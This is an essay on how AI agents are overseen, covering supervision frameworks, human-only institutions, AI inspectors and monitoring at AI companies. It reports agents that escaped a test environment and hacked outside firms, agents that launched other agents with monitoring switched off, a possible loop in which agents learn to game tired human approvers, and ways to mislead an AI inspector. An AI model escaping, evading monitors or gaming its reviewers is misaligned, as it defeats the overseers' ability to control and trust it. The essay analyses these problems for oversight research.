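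Under the constitution, Claude should also refuse to go along with other agents around it, including copies of itself, if they drift towards something harmful or contrary to what the people in charge want, and should bring the matter to a person where it can. Each agent would then be able to warn its human supervisors about the others. But this relies on Claude's training, and Anthropic wants human supervisors because that training is imperfect.

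### What supervisors need

Gaube and colleagues developed their framework from a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, in the summer of 2025. They treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers clues until there is enough evidence to justify stepping in. Monitoring works only if the right clues are available and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. The overseer must also be capable of stepping in, which includes having the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a suitable intervention must be feasible in the time available.

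Supervision can fail at any of these points, and a stop button helps only with the last. When Claude Code shows a user the command to delete branches, the clue is available, but the user may miss the part that refers to the server or not know what it means.

How hard these conditions are to meet depends on what an organisation expects of its overseers. The easiest standard in the framework is handover, where a person takes charge when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection is harder because the system may give no sign that anything is wrong. The hardest standard is for the person and the system to do better together than either would alone. The person then has to accept good outputs as well as correct bad ones, because wrongly overruling the system adds errors.

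The researchers turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. The same risk may be why Article 14 requires two people to check biometric matches separately. The trials showed that the template helps organisations find gaps in their plans, but did not measure whether the resulting supervision caught more errors.

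### Three practices in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh watched people attempt this kind of supervision. Ryo's laboratory gives agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, ordinary research tasks and checks whether they complete them in a way scientists would accept. Passi and Singh distinguish between auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it live, and steering the agent before it starts.

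Auditing caught an error that a check of the answer would have missed. An agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then average across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team discovered that the answer was "numerically right but methodologically wrong" only when they went through the agent's steps. The same method would have given a false result with a less typical fly.

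Going through the steps takes time, however. In a test described by Passi and Singh, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to find the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east.

Supervisors who monitor agents live must review this volume under time pressure. Passi and Singh recommend showing them a few telling clues instead of everything the agent does, and offer Ryo's plot of the fly's legs as a model. But that plot can look plausible even when the data are wrong. Some programming languages number video frames from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong frame while the legs still alternate. Ryo's team also examined its agents' work after each run, so the case suggests what a good live display might contain but doesn't show that anyone could use it in time.

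The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* rarely monitored their agents live. The researchers suspect this is because the developers gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. One developer found that an agent corrected partway through a task seldom got back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

These developers put more effort into steering their agents. They agreed on plans with them, broke large jobs into small pieces, and set limits in advance. One keeps a list of things the agent must never delete, which could have included the shared branches.

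It is hard to know how much to specify when steering an agent. Ryo's team compared short prompts, which gave an agent the goal and the data, with long ones, which also explained the steps. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run. Writing the long prompt also required the scientists to work out much of the method themselves, which was work the agent was meant to take over.

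Passi and Singh conclude that people can step in effectively only if they know enough about the system, can see what it is doing and can control it. In the products they have studied, companies mostly offer ways to step in and neglect the rest, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work. Passi and Singh want developers to let users click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. They want employers to give users the time, training and authority to supervise, so that users don't take the blame for failures they could not prevent.

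### The ironies of automation

Better displays and more time might not be enough if supervising machines makes people worse at it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the task or knows about the current situation. Yet the operator has to take over when the machine fails, which tends to happen in the rarest and hardest cases.

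*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They consider human supervision essential, and blame the way companies now design and deploy agents for wearing down the skills it requires.

Relying on AI can cause two kinds of harm. The first is that people become less familiar with the work in hand. One developer spent a good deal of time working out how to make a small change, something like a font size, because an agent had written the code. Reading the code more closely along the way would have helped. The second is a lasting loss of skill, which only practice can prevent. The evidence that AI agents cause this is thinner. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi rely on users' own reports, research on other kinds of automation, and early findings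 of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Gaube and colleagues cite a study closer to the work of supervision, in which Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined the risk of deskilling among doctors who use AI during colonoscopies.

Passi also co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy* and the study of the 17 developers, so the agreement among the three works is weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

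The position paper describes a further danger, which Bainbridge's machines did not pose because they did not learn from their operators. Developers often use people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well, but a tired supervisor approves whatever reads smoothly. If training rewards those approvals, agents may learn to produce confident summaries and simple plans that discourage close reading, which makes the next supervisor even less attentive. This would be reward hacking, with a person as the judge instead of an AI. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi present this loop as a possibility and don't show it happening in a deployed agent.

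Their remedies fall into six groups, some for the companies that build agents and some for the organisations that use them:

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent submits a finished piece of work for review instead of asking about every step |
| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation plants known errors to see whether reviewers catch them |
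| Training | Reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI |
| Workload | Reviewers take compulsory breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | The reviewer is someone who gains nothing from approving the work |

Breaks, rotation and planted errors still work when reviewers are too tired to notice their own fatigue. Planted errors also let an organisation estimate its reviewers' miss rate directly, which it can't do from approval figures. But monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to judge their performance. Reviewers who know they are being timed may also learn to appear careful without checking properly. Friction may be unpopular, since early evidence suggests that users dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. The paper takes most of these measures from research on other technologies and does not test the combination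 on AI agents.

One objection is that people will adapt to supervising agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns a page to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan that the person has to keep in mind. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Another objection is that better-behaved models will make close supervision unnecessary. Passi and Singh argue that in the meantime, an agent that is nearly always right can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because its supervisor has fewer errors to learn from and less reason to expect the next one.

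Role design would change current practice the most. The Claude Code user who approves each command also wants the job finished, and so has a reason to say yes. Separating the two roles would require a second person who understands the work well enough to refuse it, and who keeps doing some of it by hand to maintain that understanding. An organisation that adopted agents to save on skilled labour would have to spend some of the savings on that person.

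## The case for institutions in which only people decide

Even a reviewer who gains nothing from approving an agent's work is usually paid by the company that wants the agent to succeed, while a regulator, court or treaty body is not. Supporters of human-only institutions want such bodies to make the decisions with the widest effects, such as whether a company may release a model, which uses of AI a country forbids, and whether armed forces may connect AI to their weapons.

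The term "human-only institution" can mean two things. In the looser version, AI may help with the analysis but only people make the decision, as when officials rule on a release after reading an AI summary of the test logs. In the strict version, people also do the analysis without AI, so the officials read the logs, question the engineers and write the assessment themselves.

### What institutions offer

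Much of the appeal of human-only institutions is their independence. Anthropic makes both Claude Code's agent and its approver, whereas a regulator gets its money and mandate from a legislature and loses no sales when it refuses a release. Its officials can also ask whether anyone should use a system at all, which doesn't come up when an overseer reviews one command at a time.

Institutions also have legitimacy, meaning the standing to decide for other people, which AI systems and their makers lack. A legislature has this standing because the people it binds can vote its members out, and a court has it because the law grants it jurisdiction and the losing side can usually appeal.

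A regulator with the right powers can also force an unwilling company to open its records, pay damages or withdraw a model, and can do this to every company in the market at once. An AI reviewer can block a command and a user can press stop, but neither can force a company to do any of these things.

Finally, people do not share the faults of AI systems. If every leading model had picked up the same blind spot in training, or an attacker had found wording that persuades all of them to approve a request, adding more AI overseers would give little protection. People have common blind spots too, but a defect in a model does not affect how a judge assesses a witness's testimony.

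The looser version keeps its full legitimacy and force, because both depend on who decides. But it can be less independent and less immune to shared faults, since these depend on where the evidence comes from. Officials who rely on an AI summary can repeat its errors without noticing. The strongest argument for the strict version is that an assessment made without AI systems may be the only check still working if those systems prove untrustworthy in a way that nobody has detected.

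The strongest case for the looser version is that a regulator without AI may see less and so depend more on the company. The transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, for example, were far too long for one person to read. Without AI, a regulator could read a small sample of such a record or accept the company's account of it, which the company may well have used AI to write. The strict version is therefore most practical where there is little enough evidence for people to examine, or where they can gather it themselves by visiting a site or questioning a witness. In other cases, officials can recover part of its protection by reading a random sample of the records before they open the AI summary.

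### Human control of nuclear weapons

The best-known commitment to leave a decision to people concerns nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). France, Britain and the United States had taken a similar position in 2022, according to an article in the defence publication War on the Rocks.

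The Lima statement adopts the looser version. It covers only the decision to use the weapons, so both countries can still have AI interpret sensor readings, assess whether an attack is under way and draw up the options. American policy went a little further. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that the Biden administration wanted a human "in the loop" for informing nuclear decisions as well as executing them, which includes a person in the analysis but still allows AI to be used for it.

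In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Daryl Kimball (2026) quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission, where they help interpret large streams of data. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a group that campaigns against nuclear dangers, warns that the speed this allows may leave people too little time to oversee key decisions or the plans behind them.

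The legal scholars Daniele Amoroso and Diego Mauri and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that human control over the final decision is not enough. They accept that decision-support systems formally preserve human authority over the use of force. But when time is short and the system is opaque, the person with that authority may have little real influence on the outcome. One of their two scenarios is nuclear early warning, where the task itself leaves little time. They want to extend the standard of meaningful human control to the systems that advise commanders. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* adds that international talks have paid noticeably less attention to the nuclear risks of decision-support systems than to the battlefield effects of autonomous weapons.

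AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues, by contrast, that using nuclear weapons will always be a decision about politics and war, so AI will not take the role it has in films and simulations. This is a good reason to doubt that a president would simply obey a machine's recommendation, but it does less to answer the worry about early warning. A president who carefully weighs the politics of retaliation still needs to know whether any missiles are coming, and that belief may have come from an AI system. War on the Rocks similarly argues that preventing AI from taking control of the weapons does little to reduce the risk of an unintended launch. A strict rule for this case could require at least one source of warning that people read without AI, before anyone may act on the others.

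### What followed the Lima statement

Other countries tried to turn the principle into a global demand. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), also known as resolution 80/23, called for human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, which include much of what happens before the decision to fire. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against, as did the United States, Britain and France, although those last three had endorsed the narrower principle. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the nine opponents, so it must have abstained.

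The United States and Russia had also opposed a broader resolution on military AI that autumn. The resolution passed in committee by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

The United States and China made more progress with each other. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

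After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should "always be involved" in military decisions made with AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is a weaker requirement than "control", and even a hurried approval might satisfy it. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell what would count as a breach.

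Pope Leo XIV had described this kind of gap a few weeks earlier, in a speech to AI scientists on 30 October 2026. He argued that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, and that the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. Catholic World News reports that he also wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to remain under human oversight. He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. If a court could hold an AI system liable for a death, the company behind it could blame the system.

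The nuclear case fits the Pope's diagnosis, because the two governments agreed on a principle long before they agreed on how to apply it. But countries that share a principle may still disagree about which institution should apply it. In November 2026 a UN committee voted on a draft that would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the draft passed by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the European Union.

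### Slowing down together

AI companies face a similar problem with one another. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. It said that their employers might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and that society might need more time. But each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for that purpose.

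The signatories ask for the means to slow down, without specifying when to use them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the request as preparation in case a slowdown becomes necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They numbered 1,324 by early August, according to the software writer Willison (2026). The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

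Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) relates the letter to other events that summer. In June, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face.

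In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Two companies that would both prefer a joint slowdown to a race can face this problem, since each can take the lead by carrying on if the other slows down, and will fall behind by slowing down if the other carries on. A promise to slow down is therefore not enough. Each company needs to know that someone will detect a rival's breach and impose a penalty that outweighs the gain. An institution's power to compel matters most in such cases.

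A government can also permit cooperation that companies might be afraid to try, since an agreement between competitors to delay their products may break competition law. Some of the letter's signatories don't want to wait for governments to act. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a personal comment that the companies should start designing such mechanisms voluntarily.

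The letter is strong evidence that people inside the industry think voluntary restraint by a single company won't work. It is weaker evidence for the human-only channel, because it does not specify who should decide when to slow down, and some of the technical tools it asks for may use AI. The US government also cannot compel a Chinese company as it can an American one. No regulator has authority over both countries, so they would have to rely on an agreement that let each check the other's compliance.

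### Torges's argument that people must coordinate first

Stefan Torges argues against leaving such agreements to AI systems, which companies might hope to do because the systems could negotiate faster and perhaps better than people. He wrote his essay, *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how advanced AI could cause severe suffering or conflict. The essay starts from the premise that several very powerful systems, built by different developers, may one day have to bargain with one another. If the bargaining fails, the result could be as bad as a war between nuclear powers, or worse.

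The next premise is that giving each system the right goals does not remove the danger. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the American and Soviet governments nearly caused a total nuclear war, which both regarded as a catastrophe. Two AI systems could likewise do exactly what their developers wanted and still fail to reach a deal.

Greater intelligence would not remove it either. Torges uses a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two friends want to go to a concert together but disagree about which one. Suppose two AI systems have to divide some territory. They can use a rule that produces the largest total benefit or one that divides the benefit more equally, and if they insist on different rules, they fight. The payoffs below are illustrative, with System 1's listed first.

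| | System 2 insists on the largest total | System 2 insists on equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 insists on the largest total | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| System 1 insists on equal shares | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both systems would rather agree on either rule than fight, but System 1 prefers the rule that gives the largest total and System 2 prefers the one that gives equal shares. Greater intelligence does not settle which of them should give way. If they choose simultaneously without communicating, there is one equilibrium in which each insists on its favourite rule two times in three. They then fail to agree in five cases out of nine, and each does worse on average than it would under either agreement.

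Differences in belief can cause the same failure. One system may be prepared to carry out a threat that the other treats as a bluff. Each interprets the evidence using its own starting assumptions, or priors, and Torges argues that no rule of rationality identifies one correct set.

Torges argues that even a sensible AI system might refuse a poor offer when the alternative is war, because it may have committed itself in advance to refusing unfair offers so that others cannot exploit it. It could have acquired such a commitment in training or by imitating people. A system that accepted every offer would avoid war, but developers probably would not build one that was so easy to exploit. The systems also cannot always try a small conflict and then resume negotiating, because their weapons may be too destructive or their commitments irrevocable.

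Torges then argues that separate development makes such clashes more likely, because each system learns to deal with the partners it meets in training. His evidence comes from studies of people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Average offers usually fell between 42% and 48% among Western university students, but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. Torges also cites studies in which people from different cultures cooperated less with each other, but considers this evidence weak because ordinary distrust of strangers could explain it.

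A regress rules out delegation. The systems could try to agree on a rule for settling their disagreement, but any such rule would favour one of them, so they would have to bargain over the rule too. Training may also have fixed their preferences by then.

Torges thinks today's developers are better placed to agree because they know less. Suppose two developers each think they have an even chance of ending up in System 1's position. The rule that produces the largest total is then worth 2.5 to each on average, while equal shares are worth 2, so both prefer the largest total. People also tend to fear a catastrophe more than they value a larger share, which should make them more willing to settle.

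Torges concludes that developers should coordinate before they deploy such systems. They could train their systems to be compatible or build one system together. He tentatively prefers the joint system, but suspects that companies will often find compatibility cheaper. Unlike a pact to slow down, an agreement on compatible training would also largely enforce itself, because a company that broke it would make its own system more likely to clash with others.

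Torges accepts that sufficiently reasonable systems might agree on a common rule through discussion, but says no one can count on training to produce such systems. The regress therefore shows that delegation is risky, but not that it must fail. The advantage of ignorance will also shrink, because a company with a clear lead can already guess which rules would favour it, and its guesses will improve as its systems approach deployment.

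Torges includes "AI-assisted humans" among the far-sighted successors who would find agreement harder, which provides an unusual argument for the strict version. Officials who use AI to calculate exactly what their country would gain from each possible treaty may find more to disagree about than officials who know only that they want to avoid a war. The less informed officials may settle for terms that leave both countries worse off than necessary, but Torges accepts that risk because he worries more about catastrophe than about lost gains.

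His argument is also about developers, and two companies could agree on rules that suit both at everyone else's expense. A public institution would have to take part for the agreement to have any legitimacy.

### AI mediators

Supporters of AI intermediaries have a partial answer to Torges. A neutral AI system could help rivals bargain, so they wouldn't have to leave the bargaining to their own systems. In the simplest proposal, an AI facilitator interviews everyone in a group separately, maps where they agree and disagree, and drafts a statement. It then revises the draft until no one objects or the remaining dispute is clear. Researchers built an early version, the Habermas Machine, in 2024, and participants found it useful.

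A more ambitious scheme gives each side an AI delegate that learns what that side wants. A neutral mediator then hears both sides in confidence and searches for a deal they would both accept. For instance, two AI companies might be willing to slow down on the same terms but unwilling to tell each other how far their research has got. A mediator that kept their secrets could find those terms. This arrangement fits the looser version if people then approve or reject the mediator's proposal, but not if an AI arbitrator issues rulings that bind the parties unless someone appeals to a person.

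Mediation faces considerable obstacles. Each side can sometimes get a better deal by misleading the mediator, and game theory shows that no design can remove this temptation without also preventing many worthwhile deals. Current systems are not secure enough for secrets this important. A tool that helps rivals cooperate in private could also help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup.

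Torges's regress applies here too, because a mediator needs some standard for a good deal. Rivals who cannot agree on how to divide the gains may also be unable to agree on who should propose the division. People would still have to choose the mediator themselves, and they would find it easier to do so early, before they know whom its standard of fairness will favour.

### Inspectors that report only a verdict

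A deal to slow down also needs someone to check that both sides keep to it. Human inspectors are hard to accept because they remember what they see. An AI inspector could examine a company's secrets, answer an agreed question and then be erased.

The two sides would first hire the inspector jointly and agree on the questions, for example whether either company had trained a model with more computing power than the agreement allows. The inspector would read the company's internal data and ask for anything that seemed missing. It would then send both sides the same short report, in which it would answer the questions and say whether it had proper access or noticed attempts to mislead it. Finally, whoever runs the inspector would delete the data.

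The inspected company would have to trust that the inspector had no hidden way to send information out and that the deletion was real. The verdicts could also reveal information. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish among more than a million possibilities, so a rival free to ask new questions every week could learn a great deal without seeing any documents. Fixing the questions in the agreement limits how much a rival can learn. The company would also want a right of reply, because a false accusation could lead to penalties or cause the agreement to collapse.

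The rival relying on the verdict fears instead that the company might show the inspector convincing false records, do the forbidden training in a data centre missing from those records, or hide instructions in its files to influence the inspector. One suggestion is to build prototypes and measure how often they can tell real surroundings from counterfeit ones. People could help from outside by comparing the company's records with things that are hard to hide, such as its buildings and electricity use.

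Both sides would need to know that the AI inspector running on the machine was the program they had examined, and that nobody had trained it to favour one of them. Examining the program would not rule out such a bias, because nobody can yet detect one reliably from a model's internal numbers. An inspector built from the same kind of model as the systems it was checking might also share a fault that hid a violation.

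For these reasons, claims about a company's accounts or supply chain look like a better starting point than a treaty between great powers. Even if the technology matured, a human institution would still be necessary, because the inspector could report a breach but a government or treaty body would have to decide whether to believe the report and how to respond.

### Who knows enough to regulate?

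An institution can have every legal power it needs and still not know what to ask. The World Economic Forum's July 2026 article *The oversight paradox* gives the example of the EU's AI Office, which has to draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates. The article attributes this to an imbalance of competence in the field, not to conspiracy. Elected bodies have a related difficulty because the technical facts about a model are hard to put in terms a parliament can debate.

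This weakens the claim to independence, because a regulator that learns about risks from a company's engineers may adopt their view of which risks matter, even if everyone involved is honest. Hiring more experts may not be enough. The same article cites a test of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65% and the leading model in 2026 scores about 94%. Officials with doctorates could still struggle to tell when such a model had made a subtle scientific mistake.

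The article proposes three remedies. Rules should require overseers to show that they can overrule a system, not just that they are present. Professionals should regularly work without AI, as pilots fly without the autopilot. And democratic institutions should train "bridge actors", who understand what a model does and can explain it in terms of public accountability. A regulator that followed the strict version for some of its cases would give its staff practice in working without AI. However, the article gives no example of a regulator that has used these remedies to close the gap.

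Britain offers some evidence that a government can acquire its own expertise. AISI's staff test advanced models themselves, so they do not have to rely on what companies tell them. But during one such test their agents took actions against real people, which shows that this kind of expertise carries risks a body that only reads reports would avoid.

A regulator may not need as many experts as the company it regulates. It can require the company to prove that a model is safe and invite outside critics to challenge the proof, as a court hears expert witnesses from both sides. The debate experiment by Carro and colleagues gives this some support. People gained from hearing two opposed debaters but not from hearing a single adviser, which is the position of an agency that hears only from the company. However, the human judges were still often wrong after the debates.

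Under the looser version, officials could also use AI to fill the gap in their expertise. But the companies they regulate make many of the most capable systems, so officials would still depend on those companies for expertise. An agency can reduce this dependence by checking one company's model with a competitor's, or by running a model on its own computers. Neither step helps if the model used for checking has the same fault the agency is looking for.

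## The case for dividing the work among all three

A regulator that uses one company's model to check a competitor's already mixes channels of oversight. Some people want to do this deliberately and give each channel the work it does best. AI systems would check everything, since only they can read so much. Human reviewers would judge the cases that the AI systems escalate and examine a sample of the rest. Institutions would set the rules and hold the companies and their reviewers to account.

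In the case of the branches, an AI reviewer would stop the command and the user would say which branches they meant. The company's board would already have decided whether agents may delete shared work at all.

### Barak, Brundage and the pressure of competition

In a July 2026 exchange with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, gave a version of this view in which AI systems would do the monitoring and people would "monitor the monitors". His essay *All Watched Over* (2026), published that month on the blog Windows on Theory, gives a political reason for keeping people and institutions involved. He argues that no company, government or AI system should have a monopoly on intelligence, and that a model's good character is "never a substitute for our democratic process". He writes that not all US presidents have been saints,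 and that the country has relied on checks and balances.

Brundage worried that competition would erode human oversight. He used to lead OpenAI's work on readiness for very capable AI and now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, explains how this could happen. A research process runs only as fast as its slowest stage, so the more of it a company automates, the more it gains by removing the next human check. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions at the company spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, so without the wait they would finish in about a fifth of the time. Some of that waiting is for new instructions rather than approval, but The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* also reports that human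 code review has become a bottleneck there.

Barak argues that market forces need not lead people to cede control, because people, institutions and legislators can choose how to trade efficiency against safety and freedom. But companies face a prisoner's dilemma, so his argument depends on legislators who will bind all the competitors.

Illinois has taken a step in this direction with a law that Brundage's institute endorsed. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the law will require developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, starting in January 2028. Pistillo and colleagues report that leading companies expect AI agents to be developing their successors without human involvement by some point in 2027 or 2028, so the first audits could come after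 humans have stopped reviewing that development.

### Rules for allocating a decision

Proposals for dividing the work sort decisions by four main criteria: whether someone can undo them, how much harm they can do, how often they arise, and whether reasonable people would dispute them.

The simplest rules concentrate on reversibility and harm. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent must ask a person if

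p < τ, or the action is irreversible, or cost > B,

where p is the estimated chance of success, τ is the lowest acceptable chance and B is the most the agent may spend by itself. Any one of the three conditions is enough. A weakness is that p may come from the agent, and current models tend to be overconfident, as Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind note in *Intelligent AI Delegation*.

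A bank might want more options than having an agent ask for approval or act without it. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes four grades of oversight. The agent acts alone when an action is reversible and the stakes are low. In intermediate cases, people review its actions afterwards. Above a set amount or level of risk, a person must approve first, and some actions stay off limits to agents. People at each bank would still have to choose the thresholds.

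Frequency matters because human attention is limited. Management researchers call the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively the "span of control". Tomašev and colleagues ask how many AI agents an expert can similarly oversee without too much fatigue or error. A decision that comes up thousands of times a day comes up too often for any plausible span of control. But frequent decisions are not always routine, so the checklist in *When Not to Automate* (2026) also includes how often exceptions occur. A task with many exceptions needs more human judgement, even if each case looks small.

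The test of dispute separates questions of fact from questions of preference or value. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a compelling logo, which an agent can't reliably produce unless a person says what they like. One customer can settle that question, but if a decision affects many people who disagree, the argument from standing applies, and an institution with authority over them should decide.

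The tests can conflict. Sending an email is frequent, which favors an AI reviewer, but also irreversible, which favors a human one. One solution is to make the action reversible, for instance by holding each email for ten minutes so that the sender can cancel it. Another is to have a person approve a whole plan instead of each action. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a Claude Code feature called Plan Mode, in which the user reviews and edits the agent's intended steps before it starts. Anthropic introduced it partly to reduce approval fatigue.

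### A command, a release and a training run

The table applies the four tests to running a shell command, releasing a model and suspending a model's training. A shell command is a typed instruction to a computer's operating system, such as one to copy or delete a file.

| Test | Running a shell command | Releasing a model | Suspending a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo it? | Usually | Only in part | Yes, by resuming from a saved copy |
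| How much harm can it do? | Usually little | Potentially a great deal | Lost time and money |
| How often does it arise? | Constantly | A few times a year | Rarely |
| Would reasonable people dispute it? | Seldom | Often | Often, if the suspension is long |

An AI reviewer should handle most shell commands, except those that destroy something nobody can restore or whose authorisation is unclear. The command to delete the branches may fall under both exceptions, so the reviewer should pass it to the user. If the team keeps a backup of the server, a mistaken deletion does much less harm, and the reviewer can save its questions to the user for more serious commands.

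All four tests favour having people decide whether to release a model. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that the public has downloaded. Releases are also rare enough for people to spend weeks on each one. AI systems can test the model and summarise the results, but the company's leaders should make the decision under rules set by an institution that represents the people who bear the risk. Senior staff at the companies currently make these decisions.

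Needlessly suspending a training run leaves expensive computers idle, while failing to suspend one could let a dangerous model do irreversible damage. This suggests that stopping a run should be easier than restarting it. An AI monitor could pause the run at once, and a person would then decide whether it should continue.

Pistillo and colleagues, however, give shutting down a training run as an example of a decision that companies might reserve for people. This caution is reasonable because an agent with the power to stop training could use it to prevent developers from correcting the agent's faults. Letting the agent impose only a short pause, which a person must promptly confirm or lift, would limit both dangers.

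If the company wants to continue and the government does not, the decision moves to human-only institutions, where it is unclear who should have the power. Two bills were introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. One would give emergency authority to the secretary of commerce, and the other, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give it to the secretary of homeland security. MINT Research (2026) reports that panellists on the podcast ChinaTalk doubted whether the Department of Homeland Security was the right agency to hold such a power.

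### How AI companies divide the work now

Pistillo and colleagues use "Handoff" to mean the transfer of AI research from people to AI agents inside the companies that build those agents. They divide the transfer into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions.

AI agents already do much of the work. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software. It also "leads" some of the company's AI research, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise. The share of research it leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Decisions have shifted to AI the least, since people still set the overall direction of research and approve major steps such as releases.

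AI monitors do most of the review. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from companies' published figures that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 records of its coding agents' work went to human review. Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people then read about 50 of the 100,000, which is at most one in a million of all transcripts.

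These figures don't count engineers who read an agent's code before using it. A low share also doesn't prove that review is failing, because a monitor that always picked out the worst cases would leave people with little to read. But the monitors also have gaps. Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI says it monitors "most" settings. OpenAI's agents have sometimes launched other agents with monitoring switched off.

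The institutional layer is the weakest. Companies choose what to disclose, when, and by which measures. METR's study of research at Anthropic is the most extensive independent assessment so far, but most of the decisive evidence was redacted from the published version. METR had also planned to verify how much computing power the company devotes to safety, but that check was dropped midway through the study.

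Pistillo and colleagues want CAISSI, a US government centre for AI standards, to write a reporting standard, and want independent assessors to examine what companies report. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that assessors need the same access as employees, because tests of a finished model can't show whether a company's monitors cover all its internal uses. Apollo is preparing to do this work and would benefit from such a requirement, although the figures on review come from the companies.

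### Planting flaws to see whether anyone finds them

A company can test the whole arrangement, not only its human reviewers, by planting errors throughout its agents' activity, such as code changes that secretly let an attacker in. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of these errors that neither the AI monitors nor the human reviewers identify.

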